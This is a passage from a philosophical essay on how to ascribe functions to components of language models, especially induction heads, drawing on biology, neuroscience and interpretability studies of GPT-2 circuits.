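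Coelho Mollo and Millière find the informational condition easier to meet. People who write about uranium are causally connected to it, often through other people's testimony, and a model trained on their text inherits an indirect connection. It is harder to establish whether selection gave any state the function of carrying this information, because training on text directly rewards only token prediction. They therefore distinguish a model's proximate function, next-token prediction, from ultimate functions that it may serve by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately.

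They argue that pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, can sometimes select for an ultimate function. Each situation can be described in many ways, so tracking the situation is often a more efficient way to predict text than memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. It developed directions in its activations that encode each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers flipped a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

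The experiment is good evidence that the finished model uses these directions to predict moves. It is much weaker evidence that training kept them because they track the board, since that claim is about earlier stages of training. A direct test would be to intervene during training, for instance by preventing a direction from affecting the loss and checking whether it still forms. In a Brains Blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière call the argument from text prediction the more tentative one and consider it most plausible for formally constrained domains such as board games.

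Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) is closer to laboratory practice. She proposes three criteria for when a component represents a property of the input: its activations carry information about the property, the model uses that information, and the component can misrepresent the property. She shows how researchers could test each criterion with probes. These tests examine a trained model, so two people who disagree about selection could still agree on the results, but they would disagree about what makes an activation wrong rather than just unusual.

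Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the role of history by imagining an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match a trained model's exactly. The two models behave identically on every prompt, but the untrained model's states have no functions and represent nothing, because no process selected them. Even brief training would begin to give them functions. This result is uncomfortable for anyone who uses functions to predict behaviour, because the difference between the two models doesn't affect what they do. Selected-effect theorists accept it because they want to explain how a part came to be there and what counts as its failing.

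### What fine-tuning adds

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model, training it further on a narrower objective. They might collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, then adjust the weights to make the preferred answers more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider judges who look only at factual accuracy. The model's success then depends on facts about the world as well as on which words usually follow which. States that help the model answer truthfully persist because they carry the relevant information, and so acquire the function of carrying it.

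The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's states are about anything, since pretraining produces most of what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that he conflates whether a system's states have meaning with how impressive its outputs are. A simple organism can have meaningful states, and a system with impressive outputs can lack them, so a procedure that adds little to performance can still change what counts as success.

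The reply works for states that fine-tuning shapes or preserves because they help, but not for every state that survives. As Coelho Mollo and Millière note, the method in their example also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. An induction head might therefore survive fine-tuning unchanged because copying a name from the prompt made answers more accurate, or only because the penalty discouraged change. The head could be the same in both cases, but fine-tuning would have given it a new function only in the first.

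Whether the head keeps its old function depends on how far back the relevant history goes. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994) ties a trait's function to the effects that explain why selection has recently maintained it. On that view, the head can lose a function it acquired in pretraining if fine-tuning no longer maintains the head for the same effect. On a theory that bases function on the head's origin, the head could keep the old function and perhaps gain another.

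### Other grounds for a purpose

Some philosophers derive purposes from designers and users instead. Garson notes that a camera malfunctions when it can't do what its manufacturer made it for. But engineers don't design a network's heads individually, and often don't know what each one does. Hurshman (2024) concludes in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* that the components of opaque networks lack functions of this kind.

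*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) disagrees. On its account, a system's deployment function is to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A component has the function F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by F-ing, even if nobody knows about the component. The paper compares this to Roman concrete, which lasts in seawater because certain minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans did not know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, and the minerals serve that purpose by forming plates.

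On this account, the trained model and its accidental duplicate have the same functions if people use them in the same way. The paper argues that this suits interpretability researchers, who mostly want to know how components affect the tasks a model performs now. It also claims that deployment functions allow for malfunction, which is convincing for a head that usually helps but sometimes fails. A head that has permanently stopped contributing is a harder case, because the definition requires it to contribute, and calling its old contribution "characteristic" makes its function depend on history again. The account also implies that one head could have different functions in different uses, such as a translation service and a coding assistant.

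Goal-contribution accounts, such as Dong and Piccinini's, raise the question of whose goals count. If the users' goals count, the resulting function is close to a deployment function. Using the model's own goals requires first showing that it has any.

Organizational accounts ground functions in self-maintenance. On these accounts, a heart has the function of pumping because pumping helps to maintain the body that maintains the heart. A language model with fixed weights doesn't fit this pattern, because its attention heads help produce text but the text doesn't repair or rebuild them. People may keep a model running because it is useful, but then its maintenance depends on their decisions.

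### One head, two grounds

Pluralists accept more than one legitimate notion of function, and Garson himself endorsed a modest pluralism about biological functions in 2012. A pluralist can say that the same induction head has a causal-role function in the computation, matching and copying tokens, and a selected-effect function for the task, improving the model's predictions. Experiments on the finished model can test only the first claim.

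This result is weaker than it may appear, because "function" means something different in each claim. Someone who uses the word only for selected effects could accept every fact the pluralist cites and still say that the head has one function and a way of performing it.

One can also look for both functions within the selected-effect sense. Copying raised the probability of the right token, which lowered the loss, and on some texts this amounted to learning from the prompt. Each of these effects may help explain why training kept the operation, but the training history alone doesn't show which of them is the function.

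## The view that a part's function is only its nearest effect

A heart pumps blood around the body, which brings nutrients to cells and removes waste, and this keeps the animal alive. Fagerberg and Garson argue in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions* that only pumping is the heart's function, and that the other effects are benefits that normally follow when the heart does its job. If the same reasoning holds for networks, an induction head could support in-context learning without having that as a function.

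A part's nearest effect is one that it doesn't produce by doing something else, and its later effects are those it produces by way of earlier ones. Philosophers call the nearest effect proximal and the later ones distal. Pumping is a nearest effect of the heart. The valves and ventricles each do something when the heart pumps, but those are activities of the heart's parts, not an earlier activity of the heart. Each later effect depends on more of the body than the one before, as in Craver's descriptions of the heart.

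The descriptions of an induction head form a similar chain. The head copies a token, which helps the model continue repeated text, and this may support in-context learning.

### Every link as a function

Karen Neander, who ordered effects in this way in *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* (1995), counted every effect in the chain as a function. She saw that this could lead to conflicting judgments about whether a part is malfunctioning. Suppose a mammal is infertile because of blocked fallopian tubes. Her ovaries can't contribute to a pregnancy, which is one of their functions, but biologists would not say that the ovaries are malfunctioning. Neander resolved such conflicts with the rule that a part malfunctions only if it can't perform its most specific function, the one at the near end of the chain. The ovaries can still release eggs, so by this rule they aren't malfunctioning.

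Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths, also writing in 1995, didn't give any link priority. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, reconstructs their argument, which uses the polar bear's thick coat. A warm coat would have spread even if it weren't heavy, but a heavy coat wouldn't have spread if it weren't warm, so selection favoured the coat for its warmth. The same test seems to go wrong when it compares warmth with enhancing fitness. A warm coat that did nothing for fitness wouldn't have spread either, so the test would rule out warmth, even though warmth is how the coat enhanced fitness. Goode and Griffiths conclude that the test works only between descriptions at the same level, and that descriptions at different levels complement each other. They call the result "a genuine indeterminacy, but a harmless one". For example, a neuroanatomist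 can say that a frog's visual system detects small dark moving things, and an ecologist can say that it detects flies.

This pluralism would allow an induction head to have both functions, but Artiga argues that the levels in these examples aren't related in the way the argument requires. Nothing can be red without being coloured, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two properties selection favoured, but we can ask this about a coat's warmth and its enhancing fitness, because a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness. A head can likewise copy tokens without supporting in-context learning, so we can ask which effect training favoured.

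In *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology*, Buller accepts that biologists can explain selection at several levels but denies that each level adds another function. He imagines chameleons with no predators that change colour as real ones do, but benefit because their prey comes closer. He argues that the mechanism that changes the skin has the same function in both populations, and that avoiding predators or attracting prey explains why selection favoured a mechanism with that function.

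### Different parts, different contributions

Fagerberg and Garson drop both the tie-break rule and the pluralism. On their view, the heart's function is pumping, and the circulatory system's function is circulating blood. Saying that the heart's function is circulating blood is a fallacy of division, which attributes to a part something that is true only of the whole. Saying that the circulatory system's function is pumping would be the reverse, a fallacy of composition. By this standard, anyone who says that the function of an induction head is in-context learning commits a fallacy of division.

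Fagerberg and Garson's argument from distinctive contributions starts from the fact that an organism's parts are supposed to do different things. If distal effects were functions, the heart, liver and lungs would all have the function of keeping the animal alive, and functions would no longer distinguish the parts. Fagerberg and Garson do allow parts of the same type, such as two kidneys, to share a function.

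A language model can have several induction heads that match earlier text and copy what followed it in much the same way, just as a body has two kidneys that both filter blood. A previous-token head does something else, although it also helps the model continue repeated text. Saying that both kinds of head "support in-context learning" would hide this difference, as would saying that every useful component reduces the loss.

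The argument works best for the most distant effects, to which nearly every part contributes, and is less convincing for intermediate ones. The heart and vessels circulate blood but the liver doesn't, so "circulates blood" separates some organs from others. Similarly, if only a few heads in a model supported in-context learning, that function would distinguish them from the rest. A part can also have both a shared function and one of its own. To exclude the shared one, Fagerberg and Garson must also assume that only a distinctive contribution can be a function, an assumption a pluralist would reject.

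### Finding the part to repair

Fagerberg and Garson take another argument, about repairs, from Buller. If every part of an engine had the function of making the car go, then every part would have failed when the car won't start, but a mechanic needs to know which parts still work. Buller therefore identifies a part's function as what it still does in every case where the larger system breaks down without that part needing repair. A carburettor, for example, still vaporises petrol when a faulty distributor stalls the engine. He excludes cases where another fault stops the part from operating at all.

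Suppose a model stops continuing repeated text because a later component now cancels the induction head's output. The head still attends to the right token and copies it, so it needs no repair, and helping the model continue the text can't be its function. Now suppose someone ablates the previous-token head instead. The induction head again needs no repair, but it no longer attends to the right token. In both cases it copies whatever its QK map selects, and the usual mechanistic description includes more than that.

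The test also requires us to know what counts as a repair. We can use a car's design to distinguish repairing its engine from redesigning it, but a network has no such design. If a model gives a wrong answer, an engineer might correct it by changing any of several components, none of which was broken. Buller answers a related worry about organisms by starting from the system whose immediate effect is to increase fitness, then working inwards. For a network, the obvious substitute is the system that reduces training loss, but then the repair argument depends on whether training gives components functions, which is itself disputed.

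Buller's second test is how far along the chain a mechanism controls its effects. The rewind mechanism of his video recorder turns its spindle only when there is a cassette in the machine, so it controls for turning the cassette's sprocket. It doesn't control for rewinding the tape, because it turns the sprocket even if the tape has snapped. By the same test, an induction head controls for copying after a match, because it has almost no effect when the current token has not occurred before. It doesn't control for predicting correctly, because its output doesn't depend on whether the text will continue as it did last time.

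### Healthy parts in failing systems

The argument from disease assumes that a disease involves a dysfunction, which Fagerberg and Garson define as a failure of proper function. A healthy heart in an animal that never finds a mate doesn't contribute to reproduction. If reproduction were one of the heart's functions, the heart would count as diseased, as would the lungs and the liver. Fagerberg and Garson make the same point about male glow-worms that can't locate females because of artificial light. The males' eyes work normally, but the animals are poorly matched to their surroundings.

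Researchers might want to list a model's defective components. Suppose that supporting in-context learning were a function of certain attention heads, and that failing to perform a function were a defect. Then all those heads would be defective on any prompt that contained nothing to help the model predict what comes next, which would make the list useless.

One can avoid this result without giving up distal functions. Ruth Millikan distinguishes failing to perform a function from malfunctioning, since many normal traits succeed only in suitable surroundings. On this distinction, the heart of the mateless animal fails to perform one of its functions but is not diseased. Neander's tie-break rule leads to the same conclusion. Fagerberg and Garson find her rule ad hoc and prefer a theory on which the conflict never arises. That is a reason to prefer their theory, but a weaker one than a proof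 that distal functions lead to absurd diagnoses. The arguments from repair and disease establish that we should judge whether a part is defective by its nearest effect, but they do not establish that this effect is its only function.

### Conditional functions and loose talk

Fagerberg and Garson also reject Millikan's distinction. They argue that many apparent failures without dysfunction involve response functions, which are functions to produce an effect only when some condition holds. A uterus without a foetus is not failing, because its function is to gestate one after fertilisation. Garson had earlier used an unplugged toaster to argue that a device can be unable to perform its nearest function without being broken. He and Fagerberg now argue that a toaster's function is to heat its coils when it has power and someone presses the lever, so an unplugged toaster performs its function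 by staying cold.

A response function fails only if the condition holds and the effect doesn't occur, or if the effect occurs without the condition. An induction head would therefore fail if it ignored a match in the text or strongly promoted a token when there was no match. Doing almost nothing on text without repetition would count as success. This standard is more useful than asking whether the head helped, because researchers can look for both kinds of failure.

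It is hard to decide which conditions to include in a function. If a head's function were to copy a token after a match when the text is going to continue as before, the head would fail whenever it copied a token that turned out to be wrong. Fagerberg and Garson admit that response functions make it much harder to tell whether a system is working correctly, because one needs a detailed model of the conditions it should respond to. Buller's control test offers one way to limit these conditions, since the head's output depends on the match but not on the future text.

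Scientists often name distant effects as functions. A physiologist might say that the function of a motor neuron is to contract a muscle, although the neuron's nearest effect is to release the chemical acetylcholine. Fagerberg and Garson treat this as shorthand for saying that the neuron has the function of releasing acetylcholine, and that doing so has the benefit of contracting the muscle. "Induction heads implement in-context learning" could be shorthand in the same way, but it would still need evidence that the heads have that benefit.

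Fagerberg and Garson also consider whether their examples are too medical. Biologists say that zebra stripes have the function of deterring biting flies, which sounds natural even though it isn't the stripes' nearest effect. Fagerberg and Garson reply that their arguments from distinctive contributions and repair apply to any complex system, and that some functions in fields such as ecology may not be proper functions at all. This reply is only as strong as those two arguments. The nearest effect of stripes is presumably to reflect light in a pattern, which explains little unless one also mentions the flies.

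Another problem is that the nearest effect may have several descriptions. Winning (2020), in *Internal perspectivalism*, imagines mice whose hearing has evolved to pick up the sound of a particular hawk. When a mutation makes the hawks almost silent, the mice stop hearing them. Whether their hearing has malfunctioned depends on whether its function was to detect noisy hawks, hawks, or predators in general. Mice do not detect hawks by detecting predators in general, so the order that "by" provides can't settle the choice. Similarly, an induction head's function might be to copy what followed an identical token, or what followed a similar one. If the head ignores a similar token, it has failed on the second description but not on the first. Choosing the nearest effect doesn't help, because both descriptions are of the same effect.

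### When repetition misleads the model

Consider a model that reads "The old code is Delta Nine. The new code replaces Nine with Four. The new code is Delta". The next word should be "Four". At the final "Delta", an induction head attends to "Nine", because that word followed "Delta" earlier, and raises the logit for "Nine". Suppose nothing in the model outweighs this, so the model predicts "Nine".

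On Fagerberg and Garson's view, the head has performed its function and the model has failed. The fault, if any component has one, lies in whatever should have used the second sentence to override the copying. Neander would say that the head has failed to perform one of its functions, which is to help the model predict, but has not malfunctioned. A pluralist could say that the head succeeded at copying but failed to help with prediction. All three can therefore agree that the head isn't defective, but they disagree about whether it failed to perform a function.

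The case resembles a dispute about goslings. In imprinting, a newly hatched gosling forms a lasting image of the first large moving object it sees, normally its mother, and then follows it. Jerome Wakefield, a philosopher of psychiatry, says that a gosling that imprinted on a porcupine would have a dysfunction, because it would follow the porcupine even if its mother were nearby. Fagerberg and Garson answer that the imprinting mechanism would have done what it was supposed to do. They suspect that the danger to the gosling influences our judgement, and ask whether we would still see a dysfunction if it had imprinted on a kind human who gave it a longer life.

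Wakefield's argument has even less support in the case of an induction head. Unlike the gosling, which keeps its image of the porcupine, a head with fixed weights retains nothing from one prompt to the next. It will copy the right token on the next prompt with an ordinary repetition, so it passes Wakefield's own test of whether the part would work in normal surroundings.

The reverse case separates function from benefit more clearly. Suppose that at the final "Delta" the head attends to "Four" by mistake and copies that instead, so the model gets the answer right. On Fagerberg and Garson's view, the head has malfunctioned, though a researcher who looked only at the answer would have no reason to suspect it. Someone who judges the head only by its contribution to the task would have to call this a success.

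Misleading prompts also don't show that training should have removed the head. Suppose that, whenever there is a match, the copied token is correct 80% of the time and one other token is correct the rest of the time. Without the head, the model gives each a probability of 0.5. With it, the copied token gets 0.9. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token:

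without the head: 0.693 in either case

with the head: 0.105 if the repetition continues, 2.303 if it misleads

average with the head: 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 2.303 ≈ 0.545

The head greatly increases the loss on a misleading prompt but still lowers the average loss. It would no longer lower the average if the copied token were correct less than about 73% of the time. Buller makes a similar point about investing: someone who copies all of another investor's purchases can end up richer even if some of those purchases lose money. He concludes that selection can favour a strategy for its overall benefit without the mechanism having the function of succeeding on each occasion.

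### Whether copying belongs to the head or the pair

Fagerberg and Garson's reasoning also challenges part of the mechanistic description, because an induction head can't find the right token without the traces left by the previous-token head. If circulating blood is a function of the circulatory system because the heart needs vessels to do it, then finding that token seems to be a function of the two heads together. Attributing it to the induction head alone would be another fallacy of division.

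The induction head copies without the previous-token head, but matching involves both, and response functions offer a way to divide it between them. The previous-token head's function is to record each token at the next position. The induction head's function is to compare the current token with these records and copy from the position that matches. The two heads together have the function of continuing a repeated sequence.

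On this view, ablating the previous-token head doesn't make the induction head malfunction, because the ablation removes the condition that the induction head responds to. Read strictly, the view would also limit the induction head's function to writing a vector into the residual stream, since raising a logit also requires the model's final step. Few researchers would want to be that strict in ordinary descriptions.

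### Moving the task-level description upwards

If Fagerberg and Garson are right, the task-level description of an induction head may still be true of its effects, but it does not describe the head's function. They assign distal activities to larger systems, so continuing repeated text is the function of the circuit, and in-context learning may have to be assigned to the whole model. The larger system is less clearly defined here than in the body, where the circulatory system is a recognised unit. A circuit's boundary depends on which behaviour researchers set out to explain, and many components besides these two heads may contribute to learning from a prompt.

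The view also applies only to proper functions, which a part can fail to perform. Fagerberg and Garson accept that scientists sometimes use "function" in Neander's minimal sense, to mean what a part does or is disposed to do. They favour a selected-effect theory of proper functions, but say that any theory should accept their restriction. Buller limits his conclusions to mechanisms that natural selection has fixed in a species, and leaves open whether those that arise by neural selection within one lifetime have distal functions. Training a network is closer to neural selection than to natural selection.

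Cummins's definition of causal-role functions lets a more distant capacity count as a function if it helps explain what the system can do, so it doesn't limit functions to nearest effects. A physiologist explaining how nutrients reach cells can cite the heart's capacity to circulate blood, which depends on the blood vessels. Similarly, someone explaining a model's performance on a task can cite an attention head's contribution to in-context learning. There is still a practical reason to prefer the nearer effect, since saying that some heads support in-context learning doesn't explain how the model learns from its prompt.

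## One operation with many uses, or operations that change with context

Neander, Buller, and Fagerberg and Garson disagree about which of a part's effects are its functions, but they usually start from a part with one characteristic activity, such as a heart that pumps. A brain region is harder to describe this way because it is often active in tasks that seem to have little in common. It may perform a single operation that is useful in all of them, or different operations in different tasks. The same two possibilities exist for an attention head that affects a model's output on many kinds of text.

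### Workings and uses

In his 2008 dissertation, *Cognitive architecture and the brain*, the philosopher Vincent Bergeron argued that researchers should describe a brain region's contribution by the type of operation it performs rather than by a subject area such as faces or language. In his terms, a structure's "working" is the low-level operation it performs, and its "uses" are the higher-level capacities to which that operation contributes. For a network component, the working corresponds to the mechanistic description and the uses to the task-level one. His *Neural reuse and cognitive homology* (2010) proposes that a brain structure can gain and lose uses during evolution while its working stays the same.

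In *Neural reuse* (2010), the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson explains why this might happen. In neural reuse, a circuit that already serves one purpose acquires another, often without losing the first. Evolution may often favour reusing an existing circuit over building a new one. The new capacity then comes from connecting the circuit to different circuits, so the circuit itself need not change much. Anderson contrasts this with plasticity, in which a circuit acquires a new use because the way it works changes.

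Broca's area, a region at the front of the brain, is a standard example. Researchers have long linked it to producing speech, but it is also active when people prepare movements, put actions in order, imitate or recognise actions, and listen to music. Fiebach and Schubotz suggested in 2006 that the area detects or represents "regular, rule-based patterns in temporally extended events". Sentences, melodies and sequences of actions all contain such patterns, so one working could account for all these uses. Macaques have a corresponding area but no language. Bergeron points out that the two areas could still share a working, and if they do, experiments on monkeys could help explain human language.

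The area may have processed actions before it became one of the building blocks of language. Anderson also considers that its role in music may depend on features it acquired by serving language. If so, the area has started working with other brain areas and may also have changed somewhat in how it operates.

### How many kinds of task a region serves

Anderson used a database of 2,603 brain-imaging experiments to test how common multiple use is. Each experiment measured activity during a task and subtracted the activity during a control task. In a language experiment, for example, the subtraction should remove the activity involved in seeing the words. He sorted the experiments into eleven domains, including vision, language, emotion, memory and mathematics. He then excluded experiments assigned to more than one domain and activity too far from the regions he was studying, which left 1,469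 experiments.

He first divided the cortex into 998 small regions, of which 968 were active in at least one experiment. About 92% of those were active in two or more of the eleven domains, and the average was 4.32 domains per region. When he used 66 larger regions instead, the average rose to 9.09, and only one region was active in just one domain.

The difference between the averages shows how much the result depends on region size. A large region can seem to have many uses because it contains several smaller ones with different functions. But the average for small regions may be too low, because the experiments reported 10,701 points of activity, or about eleven for each active region, which gave many regions little chance of appearing in every domain.

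Psychologists could also create false overlaps by putting experiments on the same ability into different domains. Anderson and his colleague Tony Chemero looked for another grouping of the experiments that would remove the overlaps and did not find one, though they had not published this analysis.

Even if the counts are right, they do not show that each region always performs the same operation. The counts would be the same if a region performed a different operation in each domain, or if it contained several groups of neurons too close together for brain imaging to separate. Several commentators on the article made these points, and Anderson agreed that his imaging data "show at most that neural regions subserve multiple uses".

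He therefore relies on other evidence for fixed workings. Language tasks activate more widely scattered regions than vision or attention tasks do. Long connections use more resources than short ones, so if any local circuit could perform any operation, we would expect the brain to build new capacities from neighbouring circuits. This scatter suggests that only some circuits had the right working.

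Anderson also cites cases where one capacity seems to inherit something from another. When people classify numbers as odd or even, they respond faster to large numbers on their right and to small numbers on their left. One explanation is that a circuit in the parietal cortex contributes both to spatial attention and to the representation of numbers. This is better evidence than the counts because it suggests what the circuit contributes to each task. But it covers only two uses, and two different operations might also affect each other if they shared some neurons. Anderson calls his arguments suggestive, and says it is an empirical bet that researchers will keep finding workings that explain several uses.

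### Functions that vary with context

Contextualism about neural function is the view that what a part of the brain does can depend on what else is happening in the organism or its surroundings. Craver's contextual descriptions place an activity in a wider setting, whereas contextualists hold that the activity itself can change with the setting. In *Computational neuroscience and localized neural function*, the philosopher Daniel Burnston (2016) defends contextualism against what he calls absolutism, the view that each brain area has a single function.

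iCog's essay *functional localisation* summarises the example of MT, a brain area involved in vision. MT represents motion, as textbooks say, but more than 93% of its cells also represent roughly how far away an object is, and many do so even when nothing is moving. A cell's preferred depth is independent of its preferred direction of motion. Most MT cells also respond to the tilt and slant of surfaces. Researchers can't divide MT into motion cells and depth cells, because largely the same cells represent both. The same response might therefore signal motion in one context and depth in another.

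Burnston recommends describing an area with a list that pairs each function with the contexts in which the area performs it. Such lists can distinguish areas whose functions overlap. V4, another visual area, represents motion and depth as MT does, but in different contexts. It can also represent parts of an object that bulge towards the viewer, which MT can't. In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston argues that contextualists can still explain a complex system by its parts, as long as they accept that a division of labour may hold only in some contexts.

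Critics worry that such a list describes past experiments without supporting predictions about new ones. Burnston replies that researchers studying an area in a new context should start from the hypothesis that it performs one of the functions on the list. They may then find that it does, that it contributes nothing, or that it does something new, which they add to the list. This is a sensible way to organise research, but it gives much weaker predictions than a fixed working would.

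### Having a function without performing it

Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, takes a middle position by distinguishing between performing a function and being competent to perform it. He adapts the distinction from linguistics, where someone who makes a slip of the tongue still knows the language, but for a brain area competence is a capacity rather than a kind of knowledge. The visual area MT, for example, doesn't signal motion when a monkey looks at a still scene, but it is still competent to. It can therefore be competent to signal both motion and depth at all times, while the context determines which it signals.

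Burnston had objected to a similar proposal, arguing that to explain a perception or an action, we need to know what MT contributes on that occasion. Barack answers that neuroscientists also want generalisations, which must allow for occasions when a part doesn't perform its function or fails at it. A part can be competent to do something and still sometimes fail, but MT never signals touch, so it isn't competent to do so.

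A harder case for Barack is the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in desire and fear. In a 2008 experiment, Reynolds and Berridge disrupted excitatory signals at different sites in this region in rats. At many sites near the middle, this made the rats eat and drink in a quiet, home-like place but behave fearfully in a place with loud music. Describing such a site as always competent to produce desire and always competent to produce dread seems either contradictory or too vague to be informative.

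Barack's solution is to distinguish two kinds of context. The part-context is the situation the part is in when we ascribe a function to it, and the function-context is the situation in which it would perform that function. He borrows an example from the philosopher Colin Klein, in which a piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air to drive a vehicle but can also compress air to slow it down. While the vehicle is accelerating, the piston still has the function of compressing air during braking, but it does not have the function of compressing air during acceleration. Similarly, a rat in a noisy cage still has a site that is competent to produce desire in quiet surroundings. These descriptions resemble Fagerberg and Garson's response functions, which also include the condition for producing the effect.

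Some changes in a part's context remove a competence. The superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, helps to direct both eye movements and attention. Cutting its connection to the nerves that move the eyes would remove its competence to direct eye movements. Barack therefore holds that competences are stable only relative to the network that contains the part.

For a language model, the prompt can supply the function-context, and the model's other components and their connections belong to the part-context. An induction head keeps its ability to copy after a match even when the prompt contains no repetition. Ablating the previous-token head removes the induction head's ability to find the match, although the induction head's own weights are unchanged.

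Barack's view is closer to contextualism than it may appear, since his account of MT also amounts to a list of functions with a context for each. He adds that the whole list is true of MT at all times, which makes MT's functions stable but doesn't reduce them to one working.

### When a description fits every use

Bergeron expects a working to apply to more than one kind of information, so his view is compatible with evidence that MT represents both motion and depth. MT might perform the same computation on both. Burnston calls this view computational absolutism and argues that it faces a dilemma. No single existing model describes everything MT does, so the view's defenders must move to a more abstract description. But the most abstract descriptions in neuroscience apply to nearly every brain area, so they don't identify what MT in particular contributes.

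In fact, one can always find a single operation if nothing limits how one describes it. Suppose that a component turns its input x into f₁(x) in context 1 and into a different result, f₂(x), in context 2. One can define

F(x, c) = f₁(x) if c = 1, and f₂(x) if c = 2

and say that the component performs F in every context c. This is true, but it only restates the two operations.

At the lowest level, an attention head always performs the same operation, because it uses the same QK and OV calculations on every prompt. A contextualist can accept this and still deny that "finds an earlier match and copies what followed it" describes the head on every task. The dispute is about descriptions like this one, which are specific enough to be wrong about some tasks.

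The claim that a component always performs the same operation is testable only if the description of that operation distinguishes the component from others. If an induction head did something on translation prompts that didn't fit "matching and copying", one could broaden the description to "moves useful information from earlier positions", but that would also fit many other attention heads.

Researchers must also settle on the description before they study a new task, and use it to predict what the component will do in that task. According to the iCog essay, models of how MT responds to complex patterns of motion don't predict how it responds to depth unless researchers build in what they already know about its responses to depth. A description that researchers have to adjust for each task is closer to a contextualist's list than to a working.

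Finally, the description should predict where the component will fail or make no difference. If the working of Broca's area is to detect rule-based sequences, disrupting it should impair people's ability to follow such sequences outside language and music too. Dekker and Karmiloff-Smith, commenting on Anderson's article, argued that if workings never change, learning to read should not harm older abilities that depend on the same circuit. Anderson replied that workings develop with experience and can still change in adulthood. This is more plausible than a completely fixed working, but the reading test can count against his view only if he says when such changes should occur.

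Contextualists need a similar restriction, because otherwise they can treat any unexpected result as a new function in a new context. They should define contexts by something other than the component's response, such as whether a prompt contains repeated text. Barack's view needs this restriction too, or every new operation could count as a competence that the component had all along. In a model with fixed weights, a head is expected to resume an old operation when an old prompt returns, so his claim is easier to test when researchers alter other components or train the model further.

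The table assumes that researchers have specified the operations and contexts in advance.

| Position | What to expect when a component is studied on several tasks | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed working (Bergeron, Anderson) | It performs the same specific operation on each task. Only its inputs and the use that other components make of its output differ. | It contributes to some tasks by an operation that the description excludes. |
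| Contextualism (Burnston) | It may perform different operations on different tasks, so a known operation is only a starting hypothesis for a new one. | One specific description keeps predicting what it does on new tasks. |
| Stable competences (Barack) | The task determines which of its operations it performs. It keeps the others unless the surrounding network changes in a way that removes them. | It can no longer perform an operation in the specified context, although the network has not changed. |

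## Evidence on whether components keep one operation across tasks

If a component performs the same operation on every task, a description of what it does on one task should predict what it does on another. Most of the evidence concerns attention heads. The most detailed experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. The smallest version has only 144 attention heads, so a few people can inspect all of them. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover models with up to nine billion parameters, but they usually give less detail about what each head does to its inputs.

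### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be the indirect object, "Mary", and the model assigns it a higher probability than "John" 99.3% of the time. A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and giving the remaining one.

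Wang and colleagues found that the model does roughly this, using 26 attention heads that they sorted into seven classes. They worked backwards from the output using path patching, a kind of activation patching that changes a component's effect on selected later components and holds its other effects fixed. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend less to the repeated subject, "John". Duplicate-token heads detect the repetition, with help from induction heads and previous-token heads. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup name movers take over the copying when the usual name movers are missing.

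When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name, measured as the difference between the two names' logits. The account is still incomplete, because a search for damaging combinations of heads found sets whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently.

The name movers copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through a name mover's OV map, that name was among the five most strongly promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

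The induction heads are harder to classify. At the second "John", they attend to "went", the token that followed the first "John", which fits the usual description of induction heads. Under that description, they also raise the logit of "went", but the S-inhibition heads mainly use the information in the induction heads' output about where the first "John" was. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs that carried altered information about this position. This had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

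Wang and colleagues conclude that the induction heads perform a different function in this task from the one originally described. But the same heads also matched and copied tokens in the standard test on random repeated sequences. One explanation is that they always write both the identity and the position of the token they find, and different later heads use different parts of this output. In that case, the heads perform one operation with two uses, and the usual description of that operation is incomplete. This remains a hypothesis because Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the heads produce the position signal.

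### The same heads on a second task

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for the same circuit in a larger model, GPT-2 Medium, and then gave the model a different task, Colored Objects. Each prompt in this task lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. A solved example comes first to indicate that the answer should be a colour.

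Of the 32 heads that ranked in the top 2% by importance for either task, 25 (78%) did so for both. The mover heads that copied names in one task copied colours in the other. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover mattered only in the name task, while three "content gatherer" heads, which bring information from the question to the final position, mattered only in the colour task.

A count of shared heads has the same weakness as Anderson's counts of shared brain regions, because a head could matter for both tasks by doing something different in each. Merullo and colleagues therefore tested what the heads did by trying to correct the model's mistakes. GPT-2 Medium always chose one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over the colours without favouring the wrong ones. If these heads did the same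 thing to colours as to names, making them attend to the two wrong colours should reduce the mover heads' attention to those colours. Making the negative mover attend to the same colours should lower their logits.

When Merullo and colleagues forced these four heads to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% without any new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover gave 78.1%. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as predicted. This is much better evidence of a shared operation than the overlap, because a description based on one task correctly predicted an effect on the other.

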